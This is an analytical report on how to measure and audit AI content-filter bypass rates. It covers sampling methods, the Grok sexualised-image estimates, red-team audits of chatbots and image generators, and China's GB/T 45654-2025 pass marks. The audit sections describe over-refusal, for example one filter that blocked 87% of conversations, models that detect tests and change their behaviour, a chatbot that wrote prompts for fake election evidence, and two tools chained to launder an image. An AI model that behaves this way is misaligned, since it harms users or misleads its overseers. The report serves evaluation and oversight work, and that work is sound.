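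So two periods aren't comparable if the judge has changed, even if the random sample is sound. A new rule can have the same effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. Meta plans to use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports, which could also make the new figures incomparable with earlier ones. The simplest remedy is to have the old and new judges label the same sample once, and publish both results.

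A generative service can adopt the method by counting outputs instead of views, because most of its outputs have only one viewer when the service delivers them. If the service also has a public feed, as some video generators do, it should measure both outputs and views.

### Estimating what got through

Random sampling is simple but requires reviewing many items when violations are rare. Measuring a prevalence of 0.155% to within 0.005 percentage points, about the width of Meta's range for violent content, would take a simple random sample of roughly 2.4 million items.

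Smaller samples can still be useful. In the first month of the example above, the service delivered 972,200 outputs. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 chosen at random and find 21 violations. The estimate is 0.21% of all outputs, or about 2,040 violations, with a 95% interval from 1,300 to 3,100.

#### Sampling risky outputs more heavily

The company can narrow that interval without reviewing more outputs by sampling more heavily where it expects violations. Suppose a classifier gives every delivered output a risk score, and 22,200 outputs score just below the blocking threshold. Reviewers take 2,000 of their 10,000 outputs from this group, or stratum, and the other 8,000 from the rest.

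| Stratum | Delivered | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 22,200 | 2,000 | 140 (7%) | 1,554 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 8,000 | 4 (0.05%) | 475 |
| All outputs | 972,200 | 10,000 | 144 | 2,029 |

Weighting each stratum by its size, as with flagged and unflagged outputs, gives an interval of roughly 1,700 to 2,800, about a third narrower than before. Without weighting, 144 violations in 10,000 outputs would look like a prevalence of 1.44%, which is seven times too high.

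The large stratum deserves most of the reviewers' time, even though they find almost no violations there. It contains nearly a quarter of the estimated violations, and those four cases account for most of the remaining uncertainty. They are also the most worth studying, because the classifier missed them.

#### From prevalence to a bypass rate

To turn prevalence into a bypass rate, the company also has to sample its rejections, which shows how many prohibited requests the filters stopped. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 of the 27,800 rejected requests and judge 647 of them prohibited, which implies about 17,990 overall. The estimated bypass rate is then

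2,029 / (2,029 + 17,990) = 10.1%

The true rate in the example is 10%. In real traffic, reviewers also need to see the request behind each output, so that they can count prohibited requests that produced harmless outputs and exclude prohibited outputs that followed innocent requests. A company can then estimate the bypass rate for its actual users, which no set of test prompts can provide.

The number of prohibited requests still depends on what users choose to try. If a refusal prompts people to make ten more attempts, the denominator grows and the rate per attempt may fall. A rate per user would help. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes steps to ban a user's other accounts and detect new ones. Linking accounts in this way could also help the company estimate the number of people rather than accounts.

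#### Scoring outputs again later

A filter has to decide quickly and with little compute, whereas a later check can use a slower or newer classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method at Anthropic. Immediately after Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. If Claude reports a harmful request and no refusal, the conversation may contain a bypass.

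On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. But the comparison is with another classifier, not with people, so violations that both miss don't lower the detection rates.

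A check this accurate would flag 1,560 of the 2,000 violations among the 972,200 delivered outputs in the example, along with about 9,700 harmless outputs, so about one flag in seven would be correct. The flags are useful for defining the high-risk stratum, but the number of flags is a poor substitute for a count of violations.

Later detections also distort trends. A better classifier introduced in June will find more violations in June than in May, even if the filters haven't changed. The company should run the new classifier on stored outputs from both months. It should also allow every month the same time, such as 60 days, for detections and user reports to arrive, because otherwise the latest month will nearly always appear to have the fewest violations.

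#### Privacy and encryption

All these methods require a person or a program to read users' requests and the responses they received. A company that promises to delete conversations quickly can't score them again six months later. If only the user holds the key to an encrypted conversation, reviewers can't check it, although a classifier could record a score before encryption. A developer that lets customers download a model may never see the output it produces for them.

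The company should then state what share of outputs it could sample from. Suppose it can review 80% of outputs and finds a prevalence of 0.2% among them. If the other 20% are similar, the overall figure is also 0.2%. If violations are five times as common there, which is possible if people seek privacy to misuse the service, the overall figure is 0.36%. The company can't tell from the sample which figure is closer to the truth.

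Law or ethics can also restrict what reviewers may look at, above all sexual images of children. Random sampling means reading the conversations of people under no suspicion. Removing names and limiting reviewers' access would reduce the intrusion, and a smaller stratified sample exposes fewer people than a large random one.

### The Grok estimate

Outsiders can sometimes sample outputs without the company's help if the outputs are public. In late December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users edit posted images with one click using Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many used it to undress real people in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated how many sexualized images Grok produced and posted on X in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8.

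Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. To find sexualised images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search and then checked by hand that the person shown was clearly under 18. They found 101, or 0.5% of the sample. Scaling these shares up to all 4.6 million images, they estimated about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

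The published table has no intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate them:

| | In the sample | Estimated total | 95% interval, sampling error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,200 to 28,300 |

For the larger figure, the classifier adds much more error than the sampling. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity, of 95% for its tool. If the tool made no false flags, that score would mean it found only 90.5% of the sexualised images, and the true total would be 3.3 million. If it found every sexualised image, only 90.5% of its flags would be right, and the total would be 2.7 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the sampling interval. For the figure on children, the manual check should have removed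 most false flags, but it couldn't recover images that the AI-assisted search had missed.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either kind of error. It included photorealistic people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as people in sexual positions. The researchers did not analyse the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not tell whether the people shown had consented or whether the originals were already sexualised. Some accounts left out this limitation. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

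AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used different categories. It examined over 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal attire in 53% and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The 2% is consistent with the 0.5% because it covers young people in any kind of picture and includes 18-year-olds. Both studies support the conclusion that sexualised images, under either definition, made up a large part of Grok's output on X.

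*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". This doesn't rebut the estimate, which also counts images of children in swimwear or underwear. In November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, the company said that people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. The passages that Harrison Dupré quotes contain no competing figures.

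The images count as bypasses only if users circumvented safeguards to make them. Virginia's complaint alleges that the company deliberately released a product with weak protections, and if Grok simply allowed the requests, there was no filter to bypass. The estimate can't settle that dispute, because it measures the volume of images and not what users asked for or how often Grok refused. The 23,000 images of children could have come from 25,000 prohibited requests, a bypass rate of over 90%, or from 2.3 million, a rate of 1%. The number of images matters more than the rate for the children pictured, but working out the rate would require xAI to publish an estimate of how many prohibited requests Grok refused.

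## Checking a company's figures from outside

Grok posted its pictures in public, so outsiders could count them without the company's help. Most services deliver their outputs privately, so anyone who doubts a published bypass rate has to check it another way. The checks below run from weakest to strongest, and the last two need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

| Check | Access it needs | What it can miss |
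|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | The published document | Anything the company left out or misreported |
| Rerunning public prompts | An ordinary account and the list of prompts | Filters that the company has tuned to those prompts |
| Testing with secret prompts | An ordinary account | Which filter failed, and how often real users succeed |
| Auditing logs and labels | The company's test records | Events that nobody recorded |
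| Re-scoring a random sample under supervision | Live outputs, and control over how to draw the sample | Deleted or encrypted outputs, and rare but persistent users |

### From reading to re-scoring

Reading the method can expose mistakes in definitions and arithmetic. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots and counted a test as a success when an automated judge's score reached 0.75 out of 1. They describe this as at least 4 out of 5 for both how convincing and how specific the answer was. But their formula adds the two ratings, subtracts 2 and divides by 8, so ratings of 5 and 3 also give 0.75. The error probably changed few verdicts, and readers can find it only because the document includes the formula.

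Selective publication is much harder to spot. A company could run five tests of 1,000 prompts each and publish only the lowest bypass rate. If the true rate were 1%, the published figure would average about 0.65%, and nothing in the document would look wrong.

Anyone with an account can rerun a test if the original tester published the prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 election prompts on four image generators, which produced disinformation in 41% of cases, and listed the prompts in an appendix. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too* describes an even simpler test, in which the Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest.

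A different result on a rerun doesn't always mean that the first one was wrong. Suppose a company reports a bypass rate of 1% and an outsider runs 300 of the company's prompts. If the reported rate is right, the outsider should expect about three bypasses, but there is about an 8% chance of six or more, so six would be weak evidence against it. The chance of nine or more is below 0.5%. After finding nine, the outsider would still have to rule out a difference in the judge, the settings or the version before accusing the company of misreporting.

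Secret prompts can help an outsider detect whether a company has adjusted its filters to a public list. The outsider could write 2,000 prompts, publish 1,000 of them chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. If a later version of the service fails on 5 of the published prompts and 30 of the secret ones, chance is not a plausible explanation. A difference in difficulty isn't either, because the split was random. But every prompt the outsider sends ends up in the company's logs, so the secret prompts don't stay secret and each round of testing needs some new ones.

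An auditor needs the company's records to find out why a filter failed or whether the company counted its results properly. These should include every prompt, output, filter decision and verdict from the test, so the auditor can recount the totals and check a sample of the labels. Companies rarely give such access. Steel and colleagues found that the four companies they audited generally gave outsiders no access to the safety systems in their consumer products.

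Logs also show which runs a tester discarded. Steel and colleagues kept only about 58% of their attempted runs, discarding the rest because the model playing the user wrote in the wrong language or revealed that it was conducting a test. These are sensible reasons, but if such failures were more common when a chatbot kept refusing, discarding those runs would have raised the success rate. An auditor with the complete logs could check whether this happened.

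The strongest check is to score the outputs again. Here the auditor draws a random sample from the complete list of live outputs, watches the company extract it, and has independent raters judge it without seeing the company's verdicts. Suppose the company's reviewers had labelled 21 of the 10,000 outputs in the sample as violations, or 0.21%. The auditor's raters confirm 18 of the 21, and find four more violations in a random 2,000 of the other 9,979 outputs. The corrected estimate is

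18 + 9,979 × 4 / 2,000 = 38 violations, or 0.38%

Because the raters found only four missed violations, the share in the sample could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26% to 0.69%. Even the lower end is above the company's figure. But live outputs will include few attempts by the most persistent users, so an auditor still needs secret prompts to test how well the service resists them.

### The Brennan Center's election images

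The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. It based the tests on recurring false claims about fraud. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described the first round to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked several chatbots to write 100 prompts that would work in any image tool and produce fake evidence. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. Every tool the team then tried produced at least some deceptive material, often very convincing.

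The table combines the accounts in Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Only cartoon-style images in response to election fraud prompts |
| Gemini | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes; no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
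| Meta AI | Some fakes, but refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Fakes | Little change |

One generator improved, two got worse and three stayed about the same. The title of Ahmed and Doyle's (2026) account of the October round, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, fits only two of the six. Ahmed's examples show which way each generator moved, but without the number of successes per generator we can't tell how far.

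The change at Meta AI was in its response to a single prompt, which it refused in April and answered in October. In the Canadian audit, repeated attempts at the same objective often gave different verdicts, so one reversal could be chance. Trying the prompt ten times in each round would have shown whether the number of successful attempts rose from, say, zero to nine or from four to five. The missing watermark on Gemini's pictures is a loss of protection but not a bypass, because the service had already delivered the fake in the spring.

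Ahmed's examples also show two weaknesses that a single overall bypass rate would hide. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower mode would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label saying it was fictional, and then refused to remove the label. The faster mode removed it. OpenAI had fixed this by October. The second weakness arises when someone uses two companies' tools in sequence. Runway's generator drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers uploaded the picture. Runway could fairly record its output as harmless, and Google's tests might never include a picture that another company's filter had made safe.

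A different set of prompts produced much worse results for OpenAI's safeguards the same month. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures repeating false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results could be right, because a filter can improve on one subject while failing on another. The Brennan Center's prompts were mostly about election procedures and NewsGuard's about candidates.

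### 420 conversations in Canada

Steel and colleagues, at McGill University, ran their audit in May and June 2026. They took their categories from Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill that would also regulate consumer chatbots. An open-source model played a determined user with up to 20 messages to obtain one of ten harmful outputs, such as extremist recruitment material or self-harm advice for a teenager. A second open-source model judged the answers. They tested each output in two languages, with three valid runs per language, for a total of 60 conversations per system.

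For three of the companies, the researchers tested both the consumer product and the programming interface (API) that developers use to connect their own software to a model. Meta AI had no public API, so the tests covered seven systems and 420 conversations. The counts below, calculated from the success rates that Steel and colleagues give for each language, add up to the published total of 145.

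| Chatbot | API | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 / 60 = 62% | 40 / 60 = 67% |
| ChatGPT | 37 / 60 = 62% | 23 / 60 = 38% |
| Claude | 1 / 60 = 2% | 4 / 60 = 7% |
| Meta AI | – | 3 / 60 = 5% |
| **Total** | **75 / 180 = 42%** | **70 / 240 = 29%** |

#### What 35% hides

The pooled failure rate was 35% (145 of 420 conversations), but only one of the seven systems, ChatGPT's consumer product, came close to it. Three others failed in about two thirds of conversations, and three in fewer than a tenth. The pooled rate also depends on which products the researchers chose.

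The totals in the last row also misleadingly make consumer products look 13 percentage points safer than APIs. Meta AI appears only in the consumer column. Without it, the consumer rate is 67 / 180, or 37%, and the gap shrinks to about four points. ChatGPT accounts for all of the remaining gap, since Gemini and Claude each did slightly worse in the consumer product.

The harm categories also have unequal weights. Three of the ten objectives concern terrorism and only one concerns intimate images made without consent, so terrorism counts three times as much. Yet intimate images were a common weak point. ChatGPT's consumer product gave the prohibited help in all six conversations on that subject, and all four failures of Claude's consumer product were in the same category. The products pointed to tools rather than producing the images, so these failures are less serious than giving usable instructions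 for self-harm.

None of the rates measures how likely an ordinary user is to receive harmful content, because few users would spend 20 messages trying to get it.

#### What the gap between product and API reveals

The 23-point difference for ChatGPT between the API and the consumer product could come from the consumer product's extra filters, the different models used, or both. The API served GPT-5.3-chat, while the consumer product mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more capable GPT-5.5. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 6 to 41 points, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance.

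Claude is the cleanest comparison, because both routes used Haiku 4.5. The results differed by three conversations, which could easily be chance. Even this comparison isn't perfect, because Steel and colleagues reached all the APIs through a broker, OpenRouter, which may not have delivered exactly the system that each company offers directly.

The gap shows that a figure for one route can't be used for the other. Testing only ChatGPT's API would have overstated the failure rate of the consumer product, and testing only the consumer product would have understated the risk to people using other companies' apps built on the API. An outside check should therefore test the same route as the published figure and record which model answered.

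Repeating each test also mattered. In 27% of the 140 combinations of system, language and objective, the runs disagreed about whether the attempt succeeded. For Gemini the share was 50%. Some of this disagreement arose because the simulated user wrote new messages each time, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a service is safe. Repeating tests is cheap, since the whole audit cost about $42 in fees for outside models, not counting staff time or the university's own computing.

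### How figures are gamed or drift

A figure can be wrong because a company manipulated the test, or because the service changed after an honest one. Each problem has a safeguard:

| Problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Training or tuning on the test prompts | Held-out prompts, chosen by a random split |
| Easy prompts | An outside review of the prompts, and a run on an older or unfiltered version |
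| Unannounced updates | A version record for every result, and repeated tests |
| Special treatment of testers | Ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the tester |
| Blanket refusal | A paired over-refusal test |
| Edited records | Tamper-evident logs |

The simplest way for a company to improve its figure is to add easy prompts to the test. If 30 of 1,000 difficult prompts end in a bypass, the rate is 3%. Adding 1,000 blatant requests that the service always refuses halves the rate to 1.5% without changing the filters. Running the same prompts on an unfiltered model, or on an older version of the service, shows whether they were difficult enough to test the filters.

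An update can change which attempts get past a service's filters while barely changing the overall success rate. Google released a new Gemini model during the Canadian audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%. But attempts to generate self-harm material succeeded in only 4 of 12 runs, down from 10 of 12, while attempts to generate bullying material aimed at children succeeded in all six, up from one of six. The overall rate rose from 57% to 77% in English and fell from 60% to 47% in French. With so few runs, some of these changes will be due to chance, but a company that kept publishing its old figures by category could be badly wrong. The version record should cover any hidden instructions the company gives the model, as well as the model and filters.

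A company might apply stricter filters to accounts it knows belong to researchers, which would be difficult to prove. Results can also be skewed without the company intending it. A chatbot may remember earlier tests on the account, and Steel and colleagues note that some models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Ideally, each conversation would have a new account, but phone verification and other checks against bots made that impractical in their study. They searched the transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, but earlier conversations could still have affected the responses without being mentioned. Researchers can check for special treatment by sending the same prompts from accounts the company knows about and accounts it doesn't, and comparing the rates.

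A low bypass rate is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate. Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of the Canadian conversations outright, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues did not score over-refusal, so their 5% bypass rate could reflect either a good filter or one that blocks almost everything on certain subjects. A paired test measures both rates by matching every prohibited prompt with a permitted one on the same subject. For example, a request for a fake photograph of ballot fraud might be paired with a request for a diagram of how officials count mail ballots. If a new version reduces bypasses from 1% to 0.2% but raises refusals of the permitted prompts from 2% to 30%, most of the improvement probably comes from refusing the subject altogether.

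#### Making the records hard to alter

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. Someone who deletes a failed test from March would therefore have to recalculate the hash in every later entry. If the company deposits the latest hash with an auditor each day, the recalculated hashes won't match the deposited ones.

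The same method works for test prompts. A company can deposit a hash of its prompt list before the test and reveal the list to the auditor afterwards, which proves that it didn't swap in easier prompts after seeing the results. But a log only covers what the company recorded in it. To catch unrecorded failures, the auditor can send some prompts from an ordinary account and later check that they all appear in it.

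### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Filter failures are most serious for sexual images of children, and outside testing is also hardest in this category because a successful test would create an illegal image. Steel and colleagues left the category out for legal reasons, so their figures don't cover it. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the law has also prevented developers and child protection organisations from testing models directly, and most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a company could check separately whether its filters detect sexual content in pictures of adults and whether they detect children in ordinary pictures, but good results on both wouldn't guarantee that the filters detect sexual images of children.

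The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a "Technology Testing Defence", which the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes as a power for the Secretary of State to let relevant organisations possess generators of child sexual abuse images for purposes such as testing. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF.

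The power protects nobody until ministers use it to make regulations, so before sending any prompts, a tester should have both regulations in force and an authorisation that covers the planned work. AISI and the Home Office undertook to consult experts on the conditions for such tests. Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the regulations could also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming. The exemption could therefore eventually allow proper tests involving the images that Steel and colleagues avoided requesting.

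Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text marks this offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. There are defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and those who assist it. These defences cover acts such as possessing or supplying the tool, so a tester who creates an image with an ordinary generator would need a defence under the law on the image itself.

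### What outside-audit duties now require

Two recent measures will bring outside auditors into the largest AI companies, though neither seems aimed at content filters. In the December 2026 article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

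A company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't audited anything by then. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. Those standards will largely determine whether auditors look at content filters, and whether they recalculate any figures or only confirm that a procedure exists.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. The law resembles California's, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, so an auditor will probably examine a content filter only if the developer relies on it to prevent a catastrophe, for example by blocking help with a biological weapon.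 Filters against fake election images or sexual deepfakes would mostly not be audited. A regulator that wants independently checked bypass rates for those filters will have to require them separately, and give the auditor access to the logs and the right to draw the sample.

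## Numerical pass marks in China's standard

Unlike the American audit duties, China's national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, includes figures for how often a filter may fail. It sets pass marks for unsafe output, for refusing questions a model should refuse, and for answering questions it should answer. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*, and it took effect on November 1, 2025.

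### Status and the link to filing

The database entry *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* classes the document as a recommended national standard, so it isn't binding by itself. It has practical force because companies file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a service, and the standard's introduction lists support for this process among its purposes. Filing mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had filed 663 language models by December 1, 2025.

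The pass marks themselves are older. They first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024 (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). The 2025 standard keeps the same figures but changes much of what surrounds them:

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark for unsafe output | Main text | Main text |
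| Marks for refusals | Main text | Reference appendix |
| Checks on output | By hand, by keyword and by classifier | By hand and by technical means, such as keywords or classifiers |
| Assessment report | Submitted at filing; three responsible people sign an in-house assessment | No rules on reports |
| Another company's foundation model | Must itself be on file | No such rule |
| Suspending users | After three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day | The provider sets and announces the threshold |

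Moving the refusal marks to an appendix formally weakens them. The main text still requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others, but it sets no numerical mark for either. Under the appendix, a model that misses any of the marks is non-compliant on output safety. The 2024 document already allowed some flexibility, since a provider that missed a requirement could record this, explain why, and describe a plan for meeting it. Neither document determines whether the regulator will accept a filing.

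### The three tests

| Test | Question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by technical means | At least 90% free of all the risks | 100 in each 1,000 |
| Must refuse | At least 500, covering 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Must not refuse | At least 500, covering 13 topics | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

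The 31 risks include eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical or financial information. The must-refuse bank covers only the first 17 risks. The must-not-refuse bank covers subjects that an overly restrictive model might avoid, including China's political system, ethnicity, history, gender and health.

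The standard's "qualified rate" is the share of test outputs free of all 31 risks. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share with at least one. This isn't quite a bypass rate, because the questions don't all have to be prohibited requests. The third test measures an over-refusal rate, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

The standard doesn't define a refusal. A model might decline to explain how to spread a false rumour but then describe how to recognise one. Cui and colleagues allowed for such answers by having legal experts label responses as no refusal, partial refusal or full refusal. A provider that counted partial refusals as refusals in the must-refuse test and as answers in the other test could improve both scores without changing the model. Safe completions, which OpenAI uses, are also hard to classify because they may be harmless without being refusals.

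Providers should update the questions in the safe-content and must-refuse banks at least once a month, but they don't have to rerun the whole assessment every month. A new assessment is due after "important" updates to the model, though the standard doesn't define "important".

### What a pass proves

A model that fails to refuse 15 of 300 questions scores exactly 95% and passes. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true failure rate is 3.1% to 8.1%, so the true rate could be well above the 5% limit.

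The chance of passing at a given true rate comes from the binomial distribution. If each question independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of at most 15 failures is the sum of C(300, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to 15:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 56.8% |
| 7% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 0.13% |

The test is good at catching a model that fails 10% of the time, but poor at distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 6% one. A model exactly at the limit has a slightly better than even chance of passing. If it is also at the limit for over-refusal, and the two results are independent, it has a 32% chance of passing both tests.

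The standard doesn't limit how many times a provider may run the test before recording a result, so a provider can improve a weak model's chance of passing by repeating the test. If each attempt uses new questions, a model with a true failure rate of 7% has a 42% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5% could allow at most eight failures in 300 questions. But a good model, with a true rate of 3%, would then fail the test more than half the time, so a larger sample is a better remedy. With 1,000 questions and the same 5% limit, a model with a true rate of 7% would pass less than 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would almost always pass. The safe-content test already uses samples of 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval for a model that just passes it, with 100 failures, is 8.3% to 12.0%.

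These calculations treat the sample as a random draw from a very large set of questions, but a provider with the smallest permitted bank tests 300 of its 500 questions. If 35 of the 500 (7%) would fail, the chance of drawing 15 or fewer of them is only 2.6%, compared with 10.3% in the table. The test therefore gives a quite precise estimate of the failure rate in the bank, but not of the rate for requests people actually make, because the provider chose the questions.

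An overall mark can also hide complete failure on one subject. The must-refuse bank needs only 20 questions on each risk. A model that answered all 20 questions on promoting terrorism and refused the other 480 would refuse 96% of the bank, and would usually pass. A separate mark for each risk would prevent this, but 20 questions are too few to support one, because even with no failures the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

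A model's score also depends on the judge the provider uses. Cui and colleagues compared automated judges with the majority view of three legal experts on 249 answers. The published scores imply that one small model, working alone and without expert feedback, found 13 of the 22 non-compliant answers and wrongly flagged five of the other 227. With that judge, a model that broke the rules in 13% of its answers would score 90.4% and pass. Providers can judge answers much more accurately than this, since a panel of three model judges with expert feedback found 21 of the 22 and wrongly flagged only two. The safe-content test does at least require a manual check as well as a technical one.

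### A test of the model more than the service

The standard defines model-generated content as original content "directly output by the model" that nothing has processed further. The 90% mark therefore applies mainly to the model, and not to the filters around it. This can reverse the order of two services:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of model output | 12% | 8% |
| Result on the 90% mark | Fails | Passes |
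| Share of unsafe output that the filters catch | 95% | 50% |
| Unsafe share of all answers that reaches users | 0.6% | 4% |

Service B passes, although its users would receive unsafe answers more than six times as often. Providers must also check users' inputs with keywords, classifiers or other means, but the standard sets no minimum catch rate for these checks. Its test instructions don't specify whether to switch the filters off, so some providers may test the whole service with the filters on. Anyone publishing a result should say whether the filters were on.

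The must-refuse questions are also easy, because the duty covers only requests that are clearly extreme or clearly seek illegal content. It doesn't extend to a user who rewords a request after a refusal. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese models without outside filters and found that they gave unsafe answers to between 0.93% and 3.35% of plain questions, and to between 11.68% and 30.05% of reworded ones. The study used a company's own safety policy instead of the 31 risks, but with a 90% pass mark, all four models would have passed on the plain questions and failed on the reworded ones.

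### The case for fixed marks

The standard's greatest strength is that it limits both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A rule that only punished unsafe answers would push companies towards refusing anything doubtful. Chinese regulators seem to have noticed this early. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a 2024 press report in which people who help companies through the process described official limits on how many questions a model could decline. The report gives the limit as 5% of all questions put to the model, but the limit applies only to questions in the must-not-refuse bank.

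With a fixed mark, a small company also knows what it has to do. The standard specifies the size of the banks, the risks and topics to cover, the number of questions to draw and the result to reach. An official with the provider's bank could repeat the test in a few days. Under a vaguer duty to take "appropriate measures", the company and the official would argue about what counts as enough, although such a duty can adapt to new kinds of misuse.

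The 5% cap on over-refusal constrains providers only modestly, however. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. Those models could still meet the cap, because a provider can leave the most awkward questions out of its must-not-refuse bank or put them in its must-refuse bank. An inaccurate answer also doesn't count as a refusal, so a model can repeat the official position without exceeding the limit.

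### The case against

The most serious weakness is that providers write their own questions. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 safe-content questions, so a provider can draw the other 870 from the subjects its model handles best. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it. This is sensible engineering, but the score is meaningless as a measurement if the assessment includes the same questions, and the standard has no rule against reusing them.

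Companies can also hire agencies to coach them to pass the tests, according to telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The article merges two of the tests by applying the 95% mark to the bank of 2,000 questions, when it belongs to the must-refuse questions. Coaching may make a model safer, or it may only teach the model to handle the questions that are likely to come up.

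An official question bank that companies couldn't see in advance would be a better test. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started building a state-led safety benchmark by July 2026. The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so it may not replace the providers' banks of prohibited questions.

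A second objection is that the list includes incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image alongside terrorism and pornography, and a single percentage combines them all. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, gives the example of a request for Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Sample test questions place such efforts under "undermining national unity", although few people outside China would consider them dangerous. A high score therefore partly measures political conformity. Another country could copy the format without the list, but it couldn't treat a Chinese pass as evidence of safety under its own rules.

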